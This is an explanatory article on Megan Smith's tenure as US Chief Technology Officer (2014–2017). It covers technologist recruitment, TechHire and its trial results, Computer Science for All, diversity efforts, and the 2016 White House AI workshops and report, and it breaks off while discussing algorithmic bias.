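# Megan Smith as US Chief Technology Officer, 2014–2017, and her AI agenda

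## The office, Smith's appointment and the recruiting of technologists

Megan Smith is an American engineer and former Google vice president who served as the third Chief Technology Officer of the United States (US CTO), from September 2014 until President Obama left office in January 2017. She was the first woman in the post. Her office brought engineers and data scientists into the federal government, promoted computer science in schools and short training courses for technology jobs, and in 2016 took part in the White House's first broad public work on artificial intelligence. The post had high rank but very little formal power, so it is harder than usual to say how much of this work was hers.

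### A high rank and few powers

The US CTO works inside the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976 to give the president scientific and technical advice. John Holdren directed it throughout the Obama years. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2019) notes that the director has no direct authority over federal agencies or over the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget. The director does have access to the president, works with OMB to set research priorities, and usually manages the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), where agencies coordinate their science and technology policy. Much of OSTP's staff is on loan from agencies and other organizations. Under Obama, the number of fellows and borrowed staff rose from about 30 to about 70.

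As a candidate, Obama promised in November 2007 to appoint a federal CTO. Sargent (2010), in *A Federal Chief Technology Officer in the Obama Administration*, identified two different roles for the position. One was a high-level information officer who would improve online services, make networks safer and open up records. The other was an advocate for technological innovation in any field where it might serve the country, including health care and job creation as well as computing. In April 2009 Obama chose Aneesh Chopra, Virginia's secretary of technology, as the first CTO, with a brief that leaned toward advocacy. Todd Park, previously CTO of the health department, followed in March 2012.

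A year into Chopra's term, the post still had no official job description or statutory basis. Sargent warned that without legal powers and a dedicated budget, a CTO's effect on agencies might depend largely on the president's backing and on personal reputation and persuasiveness. Representative Gerald Connolly had introduced a bill in 2009 to make the post permanent, and the House approved similar language in May 2010, but Congress didn't formalize the role until January 2017, the month Smith left. She therefore served nearly her whole term on the president's authority, and without Senate confirmation.

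The CTO held the senior rank of Assistant to the President, and Chopra described himself as one of 25 advisers who met every morning in the West Wing. Holdren held the same rank and also ran the office in which the CTO sat. Sargent expected this arrangement to cause trouble, since "ensuring that the voice of technology is heard" had generally been the science adviser's job.

People often confuse the CTO with the federal chief information officer (CIO), who sits in OMB. The federal CIO directs policy and planning for the government's own computer systems and oversees what agencies spend on them. *Digital Service Programs* (Powner 2016), testimony from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), put that planned spending at more than $89 billion for fiscal 2017. Each agency also has its own CIO, who answers for its systems. The CTO could not regulate companies and had to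 persuade someone else to make changes such as replacing an agency's failing database.

Obama named Smith on September 4, 2014, after Park chose to move to a role based in Silicon Valley. Her official biography, the Obama White House's *Megan Smith*, lists work on early smartphone technology at General Magic and a period as chief executive of PlanetOut, an early online community for LGBT people. She joined Google in 2003 and led new business development for nine years, which covered early partnerships, pilot projects, technology licensing, and the acquisitions behind Google Earth and Google Maps. She then moved to Google[x], the company's laboratory for speculative projects, and helped create Women Techmakers, Google's program for women in technology. Primack (2014) reported in *Obama makes it official* that she oversaw the laboratory, while the White House said only that she was on its leadership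 team. Her experience was mostly in convening, recruiting and deal-making, which is roughly what the CTO's job allowed. It included little policy work and no AI research.

### Technologists at the table

The office divided its work into three areas, set out in the Obama White House's *Office of the Chief Technology Officer*. The first was public policy, which included artificial intelligence, privacy and civil rights in the use of big data, self-driving vehicles, radio spectrum and patents. The second was government capacity, which covered digital services, open data, police data and the hiring of technical people. The third was national capacity, which covered broadband, entrepreneurship and wider access to technical study and jobs, including TechHire and Computer Science for All. This very wide range for a small advisory staff bears out a worry from 2009, when Alan Paller of the SANS Institute,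 a computer security school, feared that Connolly's bill would pull the CTO in too many directions.

One argument, which the office called TQ (for "tech quotient"), tied the three areas together. Much policy now depends on how digital networks behave, so a team without anyone who understands them will tend to draft it badly, just as it would without a lawyer or an economist. Technologists therefore need to take part in the decision, rather than being called in afterwards to build the website. The office's Tech Policy Task Force was one attempt to put this into practice. Nextgov's *White House Leaves Trump a Tech To-Do List* (2017) reported that Smith's office credited the task force with work on the Federal Source Code Policy, which covers the software agencies pay to have written.

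The comparison with lawyers is a good one, but Smith's technologists were less secure. Lawyers and economists have permanent places in federal agencies, and the process often formally requires their involvement. The technologists mostly took part by invitation, and no law required the next president's staff to keep inviting them.

### Tours of duty

The people needed to fill those places could earn more elsewhere and did not want to become career civil servants. The office therefore offered them a "tour of duty", a limited period in government followed by a return to industry. According to SiliconANGLE (2017), a tour usually lasted one year for a Presidential Innovation Fellow and three months to two years at the US Digital Service (USDS).

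The recruiting relied on exceptions to ordinary federal hiring. Schedule A lets an agency appoint qualified people without a competitive examination. 18F, a technology consultancy inside the General Services Administration (GSA), hired 162 of its 173 staff this way, for terms of up to two years that GSA could renew once. USDS used the same authority to hire 52 people and took on another 39 as intermittent consultants. It also ran a shared hiring process for agencies that had first agreed to a charter with the USDS administrator. USDS collected and reviewed the applications, held the first interviews and referred candidates to the agencies. The administrator told Powner that USDS avoided permanent appointments so that new people and ideas would keep arriving.

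Smith neither founded nor ran these bodies. Presidential Innovation Fellows set up 18F in March 2014, so the fellowship already existed by then. USDS dates from August 2014, the month before her appointment, and grew out of the team that rescued HealthCare.gov, the failed health insurance website, in 2013. In an interview with USC Viterbi, the magazine of the University of Southern California's engineering school, Smith credited Park with starting USDS. The head of USDS reported to the federal CIO at OMB, and 18F reported up through GSA. Smith's office worked on the policy around these bodies and helped recruit for them, and she was probably their most visible advocate.

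USDS and 18F grew quickly. USDS had about 98 staff in November 2015, and Nextgov's *Digital Service Teams Sidestep CIOs, Lack Clear Performance Metrics* (2016) put its total hires at 152 by June 2016. 18F had 173 staff in March 2016. It had to recover its costs by charging other agencies for its work, but in fiscal 2015 it took in about $22.3 million and spent about $31.8 million, and it didn't expect to break even until 2019.

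Hard evidence of whether the recruits improved public services is scarce and sometimes difficult to interpret. GAO surveyed the managers of 32 projects at 18F and 13 at USDS. Of the 26 who answered about 18F, 23 were very or moderately satisfied, as were all nine who answered about USDS. However, some managers never replied, and a satisfied client does not necessarily mean a better public service. 18F also built Pulse, a public site that showed which federal websites used encrypted connections, and delivered the first version within six weeks. The share using encryption rose from 27 to 38 percent between June 2015 and January 2016, but OMB had ordered agencies in June 2015 to adopt encryption by the end of 2016, so the increase can't all be attributed to Pulse.

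The auditors' main complaint was that in 2016 USDS had performance measures for only one of its goals. By that December it had targets for bringing technical talent into government and for individual projects, but none for its broader aims of changing how agencies build and buy digital services and of spreading common tools. GAO's updated final report, *Digital Service Programs*, records that OMB said in 2022 and again in May 2024 that it would take no further action on this. After a decade of tours of duty, the program had a decent count of people hired and accounts of individual projects, but no agreed measure of what it had achieved as a whole.

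At a House hearing in June 2016, members also asked whether a model that cycles private-sector engineers through short rotations could last, as Nextgov's *House Oversight Probes Obama's Tech Teams* (2016) reported. There was also friction with the agency CIOs, whose powers over technology spending Congress had strengthened in December 2014. Under USDS policy, each agency's digital team reported to the head of the agency or the deputy rather than to the CIO, and only one of the four agencies GAO examined had worked out how the team and the CIO were supposed to relate. Reporting directly to the top was presumably a large part of why the teams could move fast, but it also left the CIO legally answerable for projects that someone else was directing.

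### A speech and a student program

Smith's own contribution is clearest in her public appeals, one of which led to a fellowship program. At the Grace Hopper Celebration, a large annual conference for women in computing, she urged technologists to work in public service. Several Harvard students took up the idea and started a blog about civic technology, which became the nonprofit Coding it Forward. It placed its first fellows at the Census Bureau in the summer of 2017. Nextgov/FCW's *A student-run solution to govtech skill shortages* (2017) reported 226 applications from 80 schools in two weeks. The bureau had planned for eight fellows and took 14, at about $15,000 each.

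How much of this goes back to the speech is uncertain. Chris Kuang, a co-founder, gave a more ordinary motive in Commons' *Connecting with Coding it Forward is the first time many students have*, saying that plenty of classmates wanted to use their skills for the public and didn't know where to turn. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, traces the fellowship to a class taught by Nick Sinai, a former deputy US CTO. Jeff Meisel, the Census Bureau official who made room for the students, was a former Presidential Innovation Fellow who had already tried and failed to start something similar. The speech seems to have reached people whom the earlier recruiting had already put in positions to help.

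The students also filled a gap left by the tours of duty, which were meant for people taking a break from an existing career. Rachel Dodell, a first-year fellow who later ran the organization, had looked for internships at USDS and 18F, but neither offered them. By 2025 Coding it Forward counted 700 alumni and said more than half worked in public service or "social impact" jobs. That share comes from the program's own flyer for potential hosts, and students who apply for a government fellowship were already more likely than most to take such jobs.

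### The complaint about Google

Hiring from industry drew political criticism, particularly that Google was too close to the Obama White House. Critics pointed to frequent visits by Google staff and to the number of people who moved between the two. Both appointees announced in September 2014 had worked at Google, since Smith's new deputy, Alexander Macgillivray, had been there before he became Twitter's general counsel. The concern was reasonable because the CTO's list of subjects included patents, privacy, spectrum and self-driving cars, and Google had a financial interest in all of them.

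The White House defended the choice on grounds of skill. Obama's statement, which Primack quoted, praised Smith's record of taking new technology "from concept to design to deployment". The digital teams also recruited from Twitter and Amazon, and a CTO had no power to write a regulation or drop an antitrust case. That lack of formal power is only a partial defense, because advisers shape what decision-makers hear, and TQ was an argument for giving technologists more of that influence. Still, the appointments are evidence of access. To show favoritism, a critic would need a decision that went Google's way because of that access, and the hiring record doesn't contain one.

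### The recruiting bodies in 2025 and 2026

*Exit Memo* (Holdren and Smith, 2017) listed the recruiting of technical people first among the administration's achievements in science and technology, and advised the incoming Trump administration to keep time-limited tours of duty. The Trump and Biden administrations largely followed that advice over the next eight years. USDS and 18F both survived, although Biden left the post of CTO empty.

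Trump's second administration ended the arrangement within weeks. An executive order on January 20, 2025 turned USDS into the US DOGE Service, the base for the Department of Government Efficiency's cost-cutting campaign. GSA closed 18F on March 1. Thomas Shedd, who ran GSA's technology arm, emailed the staff at about one in the morning, calling the office "non-critical". Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Shutters Obama-Era Technology Office 18F* (2025) counted about 85 dismissals, and Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025) around 90. Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025) gave the official grounds as an executive order on shrinking the workforce and an instruction to cut "non-essential consulting". The dismissed staff replied on their own website, quoted in Willison's *18f.org* (2025), that they had been doing the work DOGE claimed to want. *Learning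 From the Legacy of 18F* (Eaves and Hartley, 2025) said the team was perhaps best known for helping the tax authority build a free online filing service.

Tours of duty continued after both offices closed. In December 2025 the government's personnel office announced the US Tech Force, a plan to bring about 1,000 technologists into agencies for two-year terms. The plan had to make up for many departures. *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026) described thousands of technologists leaving federal service before the federal CIO left in July 2026 to return to Palantir. Some of the people 18F trained have found work in state government. In August 2026 California's governor appointed Ayushi Roy, who had directed 18F's state and local practice, as the state's chief technology officer (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *California names former 18F official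 as chief technology officer*).

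## TechHire, Computer Science for All and diversity in technology

The tours of duty drew on people who already had technical skills. Smith's office also wanted more Americans to learn those skills, so it backed TechHire, for adults who needed a better job soon, and Computer Science for All, for schoolchildren. Both programs were based on the assumption that employers would keep needing far more programmers and other technical staff than universities produced.

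### How TechHire worked

Obama launched TechHire in March 2015, when the White House's *President Obama Launches New TechHire Initiative* reported over half a million open jobs in information technology (IT). Twenty-one cities, states and rural regions joined at the start. In each, local government, employers and training providers formed a coalition. Employers agreed to share data on the jobs they couldn't fill and the skills those jobs required. Training providers agreed to add short courses to match, such as coding boot camps, which teach programming intensively over roughly 10 to 22 weeks. A local organization that employers trusted would then vouch for people who had the skills but not the usual degree.

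Obama gave the example of LaShana, a St. Louis woman, and the White House's *TechHire Initiative* retold her story a year later. She had taught herself computer skills and began going to a meetup run by LaunchCode, a local nonprofit. LaunchCode recommended her to MasterCard, where she became a systems engineer.

*Obama administration expands "TechHire" jobs initiative* (2016) reported that joining TechHire brought a community publicity and contacts but no federal money. The coalitions relied largely on existing federal job-training funds. Campus Technology's *White House Expands TechHire Initiative to Grow IT Pipeline* (2016) reported 71 coalitions by December 2016, and the White House's *What's Next for TechHire* (2016) reported nearly 4,000 people placed in jobs. Twenty communities had only just joined, so the others averaged about 80 placements each. Rhode Island, which federal officials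 held up as a model, had trained about 250 people and placed about 200. These are respectable numbers for a program with no budget, but there is no comparison group, and people willing to give up 12 weeks for a boot camp might well have found better jobs anyway.

The Labor Department's TechHire grants were a separate program with the same name. The department opened the competition in November 2015 and gave no preference to communities already in the network (Department of Labor, 2015). In June 2016 it awarded $150 million to 39 partnerships in 25 states, which it expected to serve more than 18,000 people. The money came from fees that employers pay to hire skilled foreign workers on H-1B visas, and the grants were meant to reduce the need for such hiring. They covered health care and advanced manufacturing as well as IT, and most of the money was for people aged 17 to 29 who faced barriers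 to training or work.

Smith was one of TechHire's chief promoters, but other offices ran it. Its director, Ryan Burke, worked at the National Economic Council, the president's economic policy staff, and the Labor Department managed the grants. CNNMoney (2015) described Smith hosting the first White House Tech Meetup, which was meant to draw attention to unfilled tech jobs. On a conference call covered in FedScoop's *How companies can get involved in the TechHire initiative*, she and the council's director, Jeff Zients, urged companies to drop old-fashioned hiring practices. She also went to Baltimore to help announce the grant competition. A later speaker biography credits her with "cocreating" TechHire, which is fair if it's understood that she shared the work with others.

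In *Your City Has Open Tech Jobs* (2016), Smith and Burke argued that four-year universities would not produce enough technical workers in the next decade and that many of the open jobs did not require an advanced degree. Smith had told a government technology forum in November 2015 that "employers are starving for more talent," according to EdScoop's *U.S. CTO Megan Smith touts expanded TechHire grant program at FedTalks*.

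### The randomized trial

The Labor Department paid for a randomized trial of some of its grants, but nobody tested the local coalitions against a control group. Westat, a research company, and MDRC, a nonprofit that evaluates social programs, studied five grantees in the trial. Three held TechHire grants: Daytona State College with two partner colleges in Florida, LaGuardia Community College in New York, and CareerSource Tampa Bay, a local workforce agency. The other two, in Denver and Vermont, held grants from the Strengthening Working Families Initiative (SWFI), a related program for low-income parents that also helped with child care.

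*Evaluation of the TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative Grant Programs* (Gasper, Baier and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the two programs together because neither had enough participants for a reliable analysis alone. Of the 952 people in the trial, 659 had applied to TechHire grantees and 293 to SWFI grantees. Between April 2018 and January 2020, the researchers randomly assigned 518 of them to a group that could use the programs and 434 to a control group that could not.

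The control group was free to take any other training, and at most sites people could get the same or nearly the same courses outside the program, sometimes at the same college. The grants mainly added free tuition and a case manager. The trial therefore compared free, supported training with whatever people could arrange for themselves, rather than with no training.

| Outcome | Offered the program | Control group |
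|---|---|---|
| Completed training (survey at about 18 months) | 42.7% | 21.4% |
| Earned a credential | 34.1% | 14.6% |
| Working when surveyed | 61.0% | 57.9% |
| Job closely related to training | 45.6% | 36.6% |
| Average earnings in year 2 | $18,699 | $17,997 |
| Employed at some point in year 3 | about 76% | about 80% |
| Average earnings in year 3 | about $22,000 | about $22,000 |

The gains in training, credentials and related work were statistically significant, but the differences in employment and earnings were not. People in the program group were more likely to work in health care but no more likely to work in IT, even though more of them had completed IT training (21 percent, compared with 8 percent).

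The trial could plausibly have missed a real benefit at two years. The programs raised completion by about 21 percentage points, so any benefit from completing a course would show up in the group average at only about a fifth of its size. A gain of roughly $3,300 for each extra person who finished would account for the $702 difference in second-year earnings, but the sample was too small to distinguish that difference from chance. Three of the programs had struggled to recruit, which left the sample a third smaller than planned. Gasper and colleagues also noted that some training programs show no effect until the third year.

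In *Three-Year Impacts of the TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative Grant Programs* (January 2025), Vermette, Schaberg and Gasper still found no effect on employment or earnings in the third year. The second year had produced one encouraging result among people who had been out of work for at least seven months when they joined. In that year, 67 percent of the program group had a job at some point, compared with 51 percent of the control group. The difference did not last. By year three, according to the Department of Labor's *Evaluation of Strategies Used in the TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative*, no subgroup differed significantly from the others.

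Interviews with program staff point to several likely reasons. Fewer than half the participants finished, often because they needed to earn money. Three of the five programs mostly trained people for entry-level jobs, which probably paid little more than the jobs they could already get in a strong labor market. The pandemic then hit both groups during the follow-up. The reason that matters most for TechHire's theory is that employers wanted experience, according to staff at all five sites. The programs were largely unable to persuade employers to offer internships or give graduates any preference in hiring. Among participants who had trouble finding work in their field, more than 70 percent blamed a lack of experience. TechHire's founders had expected employers to stop screening by degree, but that does little for beginners if employers require two years' experience instead.

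Figures without a control group look much better. *Employment and Earnings Outcomes of TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative Grant Program Participants* (Gasper, Baier and Appel-Newby, 2025) reports that 59 percent of 13,029 participants in the two grant programs earned more in the second year after entry than in the year before entry, with an average increase of $8,087. People often join a training program when their earnings are unusually low, so earnings would often have recovered without the training. The trial suggests that this explains much of the increase.

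Some evidence suggests that short technical courses can work. Per Scholas, a nonprofit that trains low-income adults for IT jobs, took part in an earlier randomized trial of four programs. Arnold Ventures reports that after six years, its group was earning $38,404 a year against $32,122 for the controls, a gain of 20 percent. The other three programs had no significant effect on annual earnings. Per Scholas had also raised completion by 37 percentage points. Gasper and colleagues cite research that credits the success of programs of this kind to close ties with employers. TechHire's coalitions may have had such ties where the grantees lacked them, but the trial of the five grantees can't show this, because they weren't representative even of the other grant holders.

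### Computer Science for All

Computer Science for All, announced on January 30, 2016, was an attempt to reach people earlier than TechHire, which could help only adults who had already missed out on technical training. In a White House post, Smith set out the request for $4 billion for states and $100 million for school districts in the next federal budget, to train teachers and buy good course materials. A further $135 million would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Corporation for National and Community Service, which runs AmeriCorps, starting that year.

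Congress never appropriated the $4 billion. The agencies' smaller sum went ahead, and it built on NSF's earlier support for courses such as Advanced Placement (AP) Computer Science Principles, a broader introduction to the subject than the existing AP programming course. Most of the rest came from states and school districts, which control the curriculum. Delaware added computer science at 13 more high schools, and over 30 districts with more than a million students in total promised to expand it. New York City had already announced a ten-year plan to reach all its pupils. A year later, Holdren and Smith counted 14 states that had acted and wrote that the goal still required more federal money. In September 2017 President Trump told the Education Department to direct at least $200 million a year in existing grants, far less than Obama had requested, toward science and technology teaching,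 including computer science.

Access to computer science classes has grown a lot since then. Smith's post cited a 2016 estimate that a quarter of K–12 schools taught computer science with programming. The *2024 State of Computer Science Education*, from Code.org, a nonprofit that campaigns for the subject, found that 60 percent of public high schools offered at least a basic course, up from 35 percent in its 2018 count. The 2016 estimate is harder to compare with these figures because it covered all K–12 schools, not only high schools.

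It is hard to say how much of this the initiative caused. Code.org and several states were already pushing for the same changes, and Congress never approved the main federal funding Obama proposed. His announcement probably helped by giving governors and superintendents a goal to endorse. Offering a course also falls far short of "for all", since only about 6 percent of high school students were taking one in a given year, according to the 2024 count.

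### Lost inventors

Women earned 37 percent of US bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1984 and about 18 percent by the mid-2010s. The share has since risen to a little over a fifth, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. According to Smith's post, girls made up 22 percent of those who took the AP computer science exam in 2015, and Black and Latino students together made up 13 percent.

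Smith argued that this was a loss for the whole country as well as unfair to the people left out. If talent is widespread but only some groups get the training, encouragement and funding to use it, the country misses out on inventions that would have helped everyone. She described the people TechHire reached as "hiding in plain sight". *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019), published after she left office, provided the best support for her view. It linked patent records to tax records and school test scores, and estimated that the country would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from high-income families. Test scores explained only part of the gap, and children who grew up around inventors were more likely to become inventors.

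Holdren and Smith also claimed that diverse teams solve problems better. This claim has weaker support. Reviews of studies of real work teams have generally found that the average effect of demographic diversity on performance is close to zero. The argument about lost inventors doesn't rely on this claim, since it depends on who gets to take part.

In November 2016 OSTP and the government's personnel office published a report on bias in the scientific and technical workforce, in which they asked agencies to reduce the effects of bias in their own operations and in how they judge research proposals. OSTP also released an "Action Grid", a list of steps organizations could take in leadership, hiring and retention. Through a project called Image of STEM (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics), it encouraged film and television makers to show a wider range of people in technical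 jobs.

The same effort included recovering women's technical history. A White House website, *The Untold History of Women in Science and Technology*, carried recordings of women in the administration telling the stories of pioneers such as Grace Hopper, who wrote one of the first compilers. Smith complained that the 2013 film *Jobs* gave speaking parts to the men on the original Macintosh team but none to the women. She reasoned that girls who have never heard of a woman programmer are less likely to picture themselves as one. That fits what Bell, Chetty and colleagues found about exposure, though their evidence concerns people whom children grew up around, and a website or a film is a much weaker influence.

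The unconscious-bias work had weaker evidence behind it. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies and found that people's scores on tests of automatic associations can shift, usually slightly, but found no sign that these shifts change behavior. That result counts against training meant to change how people think. It is less relevant to procedural changes, such as hiding names on applications, which don't depend on improving attitudes.

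### Pledges and the reversal of 2025

The administration had no power to set diversity targets for private companies, so it asked them for voluntary commitments. In June 2016, 33 firms signed the Tech Inclusion Pledge, which committed each of them to make its technical workforce representative of the American people "as soon as possible". They agreed to set their own goals for recruiting and promoting a more diverse workforce and to publish data on it every year. By January 2017, Holdren and Smith counted nearly 80 companies that had signed.

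As worded, the pledge was weak. It had no deadline or penalty, and each company chose its own goals, so a firm could sign, gain good publicity and change nothing. The promise to publish data was the most useful part, because outsiders could at least check it. But a company that improved its numbers by hiring women away from competitors would do nothing for the industry as a whole, which can change only as fast as the supply of trained people does.

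Other critics rejected the aim itself. Some argued that group targets push managers to weigh sex or race in individual decisions, which is unfair to the person who loses out and may be illegal under civil rights law. Others argued that the gaps reflect interests more than barriers. James Damore, a Google engineer, made this argument in a 2017 internal memo, and Google fired him over it. The history of computer science degrees counts against the strong version of this view, because an innate difference in interests would not by itself halve women's share within about 30 years. Men and women may still have responded differently as the field and its reputation changed. The legal objection is harder to dismiss, but it applies to quotas and preferences, and much less to teaching more girls to program or advertising jobs more widely, which made up most of what Smith's office promoted.

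The second Trump administration sided with the critics. An executive order on January 20, 2025 closed the federal government's diversity offices and programs. Another the next day revoked a 1965 order that had required federal contractors to practice affirmative action. Under the new order, agencies also had to make contractors and grant recipients certify that they ran no illegal diversity programs. That spring NSF canceled more than a thousand grants, many of them for widening participation in science and technology. Companies also abandoned voluntary commitments as the political climate changed. Meta ended its main diversity programs in January 2025, and Google dropped its diversity hiring targets in February.

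School computing fared better, though the focus shifted from computer science to AI. In April 2025 Trump signed an order promoting the teaching of AI in schools and set up a White House task force to carry it out.

### Entry-level programming after AI

Smith's case for quick training assumed a shortage of junior technical workers. AI systems that write code may have weakened that assumption. The first good evidence came from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers held up. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 13 percent relative to the least exposed occupations, even after controlling for firm-wide changes.

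*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, 2025) found a similar pattern in résumés and job postings from about 285,000 US firms. Junior employment fell at companies that adopted generative AI compared with those that did not, while senior employment kept growing. The decline came mostly from hiring fewer juniors, not from dismissing them. This is especially bad for boot camp graduates, who depend entirely on new hiring.

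Other explanations are that technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and a tax change that year made software development more expensive. The decline in junior jobs also began when AI coding tools were still fairly weak. Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, found that the overall mix of US occupations was not changing much faster than it had during earlier waves of technology. But young programmers are a tiny part of the workforce, so a sharp fall in their numbers would barely change that measure. On balance, AI seems likely to account for some of the decline, though probably not all of it. The data in all three studies end in 2025, and coding tools have improved greatly since.

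TechHire depends more than Computer Science for All on whether employers still need junior programmers, because its purpose was to help people get a first job. Computer Science for All also aimed to teach children how to break down problems and understand the technology around them, which may be just as useful when AI writes the code. In 2018 and 2019, when unemployment was low and AI could not yet do a junior programmer's work, TechHire graduates were already losing out to people with experience.

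## The 2016 workshops and reports on artificial intelligence

By the spring of 2016 Smith's office was also working on AI, which may since have reduced the demand for junior programmers. On May 3 Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and one of her deputies, announced that OSTP would co-host four public workshops on AI and publish a report later in the year. Robohub reprinted the announcement at length in *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016). Felten expected AI to create some jobs and phase out others, and he thought this made programs like TechHire more important.

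### Why the office took up AI

Machine learning had improved faster than many specialists expected. In this approach, a statistical procedure finds a rule that fits a large set of past examples, so programmers don't have to write the rule themselves. Developers then check the rule on examples they have held back. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the main report from Felten's initiative, dates the surge to around 2010, when large data sets, better methods and more powerful computers began to reinforce one another. In one well-known image recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people.

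The White House had also been studying "big data" for two years. It released two reports in May 2014, one of them from the president's council of outside science advisers, and a third in May 2016 on automated decisions and civil rights. So the administration was already concerned about software that helps decide who gets a loan or a job. In its AI work, it continued to address that concern and added questions about physical safety, research funding and employment.

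### Five workshops and 161 replies

Felten announced four workshops, in Seattle, Washington, D.C., Pittsburgh and New York. The October report counts five because it includes a June 23 event at Stanford. Smith gave the US government's keynote at that event, which was part of an entrepreneurship summit the government was hosting there.

| Date (2016) | City | OSTP's co-hosts | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
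| May 24 | Seattle | National Economic Council; University of Washington | Law and governance |
| June 7 | Washington, DC | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence; Computing Community Consortium | AI for social good |
| June 23 | Palo Alto | Stanford University | Emerging topics and benefits to society |
| June 28 | Pittsburgh | Carnegie Mellon University | Safety and control |
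| July 7 | New York | National Economic Council; New York University | Social and economic effects |

More than 2,000 people attended in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online. Most speakers were specialists. Those in Seattle included the law professors Ryan Calo and Jack Balkin and the computer scientists Oren Etzioni and Pedro Domingos, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

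Research groups at Google and Microsoft supported the New York workshop, which is a little awkward given that its themes included inequality, labor and ethics. Their support doesn't seem to have won them favorable treatment, though. *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence* (Darrow, 2016) listed Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google among the scheduled speakers, and both later became prominent critics of the industry.

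OSTP also invited written comments from the public. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) appeared on June 27 and listed 11 topics, with a 2,000-word limit and a July 22 deadline for replies. The topics included law, safety and the data sets researchers most needed. Another was whether prizes could speed up useful applications, such as faster training for low- and moderate-income workers. On September 6, Felten and Lyons (2016) released all 161 replies, which came from individuals, academics, nonprofits and companies.

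That is a small number for a consultation open to the whole country, and the respondents selected themselves. The October report cites a "general consensus" among them that broad regulation of AI would be a mistake for the time being, but their agreement is weak evidence of what the public wanted.

### Smith's part in the work

Felten and Terah Lyons, Smith's policy adviser, led most of this work. Felten co-chaired the AI subcommittee with Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Lyons was its executive secretary. Twenty departments and agencies and seven White House offices had seats on it. The subcommittee wrote the October report, and another NSTC committee reviewed it. Smith signed the cover letter with Holdren, but she was not an officer of the subcommittee.

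In Axios' *Exit Interview with America's Chief Technology Officer*, Smith credited her staff, describing the workshops as "town halls" that Felten and Lyons had led. She also said Obama had pushed hard for the discussion, and EY (2018) reports that Lyons, too, recalled him taking a personal interest. When Axios asked about accomplishments, Smith talked about TechHire and the president's @POTUS account, while Macgillivray, her other deputy, mentioned "kickstarting the AI strategy". Smith's biography at MIT now lists AI first among the issues she worked on as CTO, probably because AI has become more important since.

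Smith's best-documented statement on AI while in office is her Stanford talk. According to Stanford Report's *At Stanford, experts explore artificial intelligence's social benefits* (2016), more than 300 people attended the event. Smith told them that the government already used AI and similar techniques for tasks as different as planning space missions and forecasting employment. She argued that the harder task was to bring "humanity's greatest talent" to AI development by opening the discussion to everyone. She then previewed the request for comments, which was due out the following Monday.

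In the Axios interview, she argued more specifically that AI should help with the stubborn problems of the housing and labor departments, not only with space science and self-driving cars. Budget figures in the October report support her point. The National Institutes of Health had more than $30 billion a year for research and development, while the Labor Department had $14 million and could do little to explore ideas such as AI tutors for workers without a college education. The Defense Department had paid for such a tutor to train Navy recruits as IT administrators, and in an evaluation the recruits frequently outperformed Navy experts with seven to ten years' experience. The subcommittee still wanted independent randomized trials to confirm the results, and the TechHire trial's later findings justified that caution.

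AI was Smith's agenda in the sense that her office led the work and she argued publicly for more people to take part in it. There is no sign that she shaped the report's positions on regulation or safety, subjects on which Felten had far more expertise.

### Existing rules first

For products that were already regulated, the October report advised officials to ask first whether existing rules covered the new risk, and only then whether to change them. It also advised them to count the dangers that AI removes and to look for ways to lower compliance costs without reducing safety. The report did not propose a general AI law.

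Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who co-hosted the June event, argued beforehand in Stanford Report's *Stanford and White House host experts to discuss future social benefits* (2016) that AI poses different dangers in different products. She therefore saw no more sense in a single policy for AI than in one for electrical engineering.

The subcommittee gave drones as its example of how this should work. In August 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first allowed widespread non-recreational flights of drones under 55 pounds, but only by day, at 400 feet or lower, within the operator's sight and away from people. The agency planned to relax these limits as it learned from experience how to do so safely.

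Gathering that experience is harder for cars. American drivers had about one fatality for every 100 million miles, so an automated car has to handle many rare situations to be as safe. Airlines share incident data across the industry, but carmakers had no comparable system. The report recommended that the Transportation Department work with carmakers to share more data.

This approach suits cars and drones, which already have regulators with real powers. It offers much less where no agency is in charge. For example, the report discusses commercial software that scores criminal defendants, but its recommendations apply to such software only when a federal agency uses it or federal grants pay for it. In 2017, Corinne Cath, Sandra Wachter and colleagues compared the report with others from the European Parliament and the British House of Commons, and concluded that all three handled individual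 topics adequately but lacked a long-term political vision.

Adapting old rules also takes people who understand the new technology. The subcommittee therefore asked agencies to put technical experts in senior positions, give them "seats at the table" when setting regulatory policy, and borrow staff from universities and elsewhere. This recommendation applied the idea of TQ to AI and had the same weakness.

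A proposed "Open Data for AI" initiative likewise extended the office's existing work. Machine learning needs examples, and agencies hold many of them. The subcommittee wanted the government to release many more data sets for work on social problems, provided they revealed no private information or trade secrets.

### Bias without intent

Speakers at several workshops worried about software that helps make decisions about individuals. They often cited a ProPublica investigation, published the day before the Seattle workshop, which presented evidence that a risk score used by some judges was racially biased.

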